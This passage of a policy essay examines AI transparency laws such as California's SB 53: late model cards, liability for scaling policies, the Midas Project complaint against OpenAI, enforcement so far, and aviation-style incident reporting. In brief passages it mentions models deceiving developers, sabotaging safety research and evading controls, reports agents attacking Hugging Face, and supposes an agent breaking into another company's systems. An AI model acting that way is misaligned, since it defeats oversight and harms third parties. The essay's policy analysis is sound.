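Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* recounts how some people defended Google's late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. They argued that the delay didn't break Google's promise to the White House, which hadn't specifically required a card on release day. SB 53's deadline settles that argument. Calling a model "experimental" would probably not exempt it. The law exempts models that a developer shares mainly for development or evaluation, but Google had made Gemini 2.5 Pro free to everyone.

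OpenAI's defence of GPT-4.1, that it was "not a frontier model", would now depend on how much computing power went into the model. That is a better test than the company's opinion, but outsiders usually can't check how much was used. Developers also keep some discretion over updates, since each developer's own policy describes how it decides when a modified model needs a new report.

The larger gap is in how much detail developers must disclose. SB 53 requires "summaries" of risk assessments but sets no minimum length or list of tests. It encourages developers to match industry best practice but doesn't require them to.

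The invented payoff example shows the likely effect of a disclosure law. Without a law, the developer preferred a thin system card when each criticism reduced its payoff by 10 to 20 units, and published nothing when the reduction was larger. If publishing nothing also brings an expected fine of 9 units, the thin card is the best choice from 10 to 50 units. The fine therefore leads some developers that would have published nothing to publish thin cards, but it gives no developer a reason to publish a detailed one. An expected penalty of 2 units for a thin card would give developers that reason, raising the point at which they switch from a detailed card to a thin one from 10 units to 15.

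New York's "in detail" requirement could serve as such a penalty if the state's new office enforces it. California has yet to settle how detailed scaling policies should be. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, lists this among the choices the state makes at the beginning of implementation.

### Whether liability makes developers promise less

In all three states, a large developer must comply with a scaling policy that it writes itself, and California and New York expressly allow a fine for breaking it. Suppose developer A promises not to release a model until outside testers have spent four weeks trying to break its filters, while developer B promises to "take outside testing into account". If both release a model after two weeks of testing, only A has broken the law. SB 53's exception for honest mistakes doesn't help A, because it covers misleading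 statements, not breaches of the policy.

Some Canadian companies deleted their climate claims after greenwashing rules became stricter. AI developers can't delete their scaling policies, so the equivalent for them would be to soften the wording.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, describes the same feature as a strength. It argues that mandated transparency holds developers to their safety commitments and is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Both views can be right, because the law makes existing commitments more reliable but also makes it riskier for developers to make new ones.

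Anthropic has separated its legal promises from its voluntary ones. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law and said that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. This could let the company keep making ambitious promises, because breaking a voluntary one is less likely to lead to a fine, but it could also make those promises less reliable for the same reason. A court may not accept this separation, because SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, and a prosecutor could argue that the voluntary policy is one too.

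Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic revised its voluntary policy to drop its pledge to pause. The timing fits the theory that liability discourages promises, but Anthropic gave other reasons, and developers were weakening their policies before any of these laws passed. xAI, for example, left its specific thresholds out of its final policy a month before California's governor signed SB 53.

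Private lawsuits may also make developers cautious. In Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, the plaintiff in a Hawaii case wants a court to pause OpenAI's products there until the company carries out its published safety framework and restores an earlier promise on safety research. He relies on older legal claims such as public nuisance, so a developer's promises can end up in court even where no disclosure law applies.

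The clearest test so far is a complaint against OpenAI. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own policy required. Fortune (2026) reported that the policy called for safeguards against a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research once the model's cybersecurity risk was "high". OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as high-risk, but the Midas Project said the safeguards appeared to be missing.

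OpenAI replied that the group had misread the policy. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" but pointed to the model's safety report, where it had explained that the extra protections applied only when high cybersecurity risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work alone for long periods. OpenAI may well have intended this all along. But a developer can more easily avoid breaking its own rule if it can settle what the rule means in the report it publishes with a model.

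The accusation was possible only because OpenAI had written down a threshold and a consequence, and a developer whose policy didn't mention sabotage would not have faced it. Either a clearer rule or a softer one would remove the ambiguity in this passage, so critics could check which one OpenAI adopts to see whether the law is discouraging firm promises.

A $1 million fine is probably too small to explain much, since Anthropic would barely notice it after its record share sale, though a public court case might matter. European fines can be much larger. A fine of 3% of revenue would be $1.5 billion for a company with sales of $50 billion. The Act doesn't fine a company simply for breaking its own policy, but the Commission could treat a broken policy as evidence that the company had failed to control its risks.

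OpenAI doesn't seem to regard SB 53 as a heavy burden. It lobbied against the bill in 2025, but Fortune (2026) reported in August that the company now wanted the law to go further. An expert told the magazine that stricter rules could also hold back OpenAI's competitors, and that supporting such rules might help the company's image after its agents attacked Hugging Face. A developer that already publishes detailed documents gains when the law makes competitors that disclose less publish them too.

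### Enforcement up to December 2026

No fines under SB 53 appear to have become public by early December 2026, and the outcome of the Midas Project's complaint is unknown. California is one of the states investigating OpenAI, but it isn't clear whether that investigation concerns SB 53. The New York and Illinois laws haven't taken effect. The European Commission doesn't seem to have announced a fine for a general-purpose model either, though it has only had the power to impose one since August.

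This supports only weak conclusions. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) quotes the law's author, Senator Scott Wiener, saying in February that it was too soon to judge. The same month, Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* noted that the state hadn't yet released its official incident reporting system. The Trump administration also opposes state AI laws, so developers may doubt that these laws will last.

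### How aviation gets people to report mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to admit errors to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which cannot punish them, took over the reports under the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics send NASA accounts of things that went wrong. Analysts may call the person for details before removing the names and adding reports to a public database.

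Two protections encourage people to report. FAA rules prohibit the agency from using the reports to punish anyone, except for accidents and crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation in another way, a pilot who reported the event to NASA within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension, as long as the violation was inadvertent, involved no crime or accident, and the FAA hasn't found the pilot in violation in the previous five years. The finding of a violation still goes on the pilot's record.

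NASA has received about two million reports and says it has never revealed who filed one. It has used the reports to issue thousands of safety alerts about problems such as confusing charts and similar-sounding flight numbers. Nobody can say how many accidents this prevented, because aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same years. NASA warns that the number of reports can't show how common a problem is, since reporting is voluntary.

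The AI laws offer confidentiality but not the other protections. California's Office of Emergency Services can pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor and federal agencies. New York's office must consider sending them to the attorney general, who can sue the developer. In Illinois, the reports go directly to the attorney general. Neither California's law nor New York's gives developers immunity for reporting promptly.

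The state laws also cover fewer events than aviation reporting does. Aviation reports are mostly about near misses, but most types of critical safety incident under the state laws must involve a death, an injury or a catastrophe on the scale of $1 billion in damage. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The definition might not cover an AI agent that broke into another company's systems without injuring anyone.

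Anonymity is also harder to provide in AI than in aviation. With thousands of flights a day, leaving names out of a report protects the pilot, but readers could often guess which of the few leading AI developers an incident involved. California therefore plans to publish only anonymized totals in its annual reports, which are due from January 2027. These totals protect developers but leave out details that would help a competitor avoid the same mistake.

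Employees get more protection than companies do. California bans retaliation against staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53 to the authorities, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel. But the law covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticizes late amendments that narrowed who qualifies. Other employees, such as engineers on product teams, can still use California's general whistleblower law to report violations, but they have much less protection if they report a danger that breaks no law.

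A state could borrow the aviation rule on limited immunity. For example, it could waive the fine when a developer inadvertently breaks its own scaling policy, reports the breach within ten days and hasn't broken the same rule in the previous five years. The developer would still have to publish an account of what happened. Anthropic's late round of tests, which it reported itself, would be an obvious candidate. The waiver would make firm promises less risky without excusing deliberate breaches, but it wouldn't help developers that worry more about bad press than fines. Regulators would also have to guard against developers that report trivial lapses to look candid.
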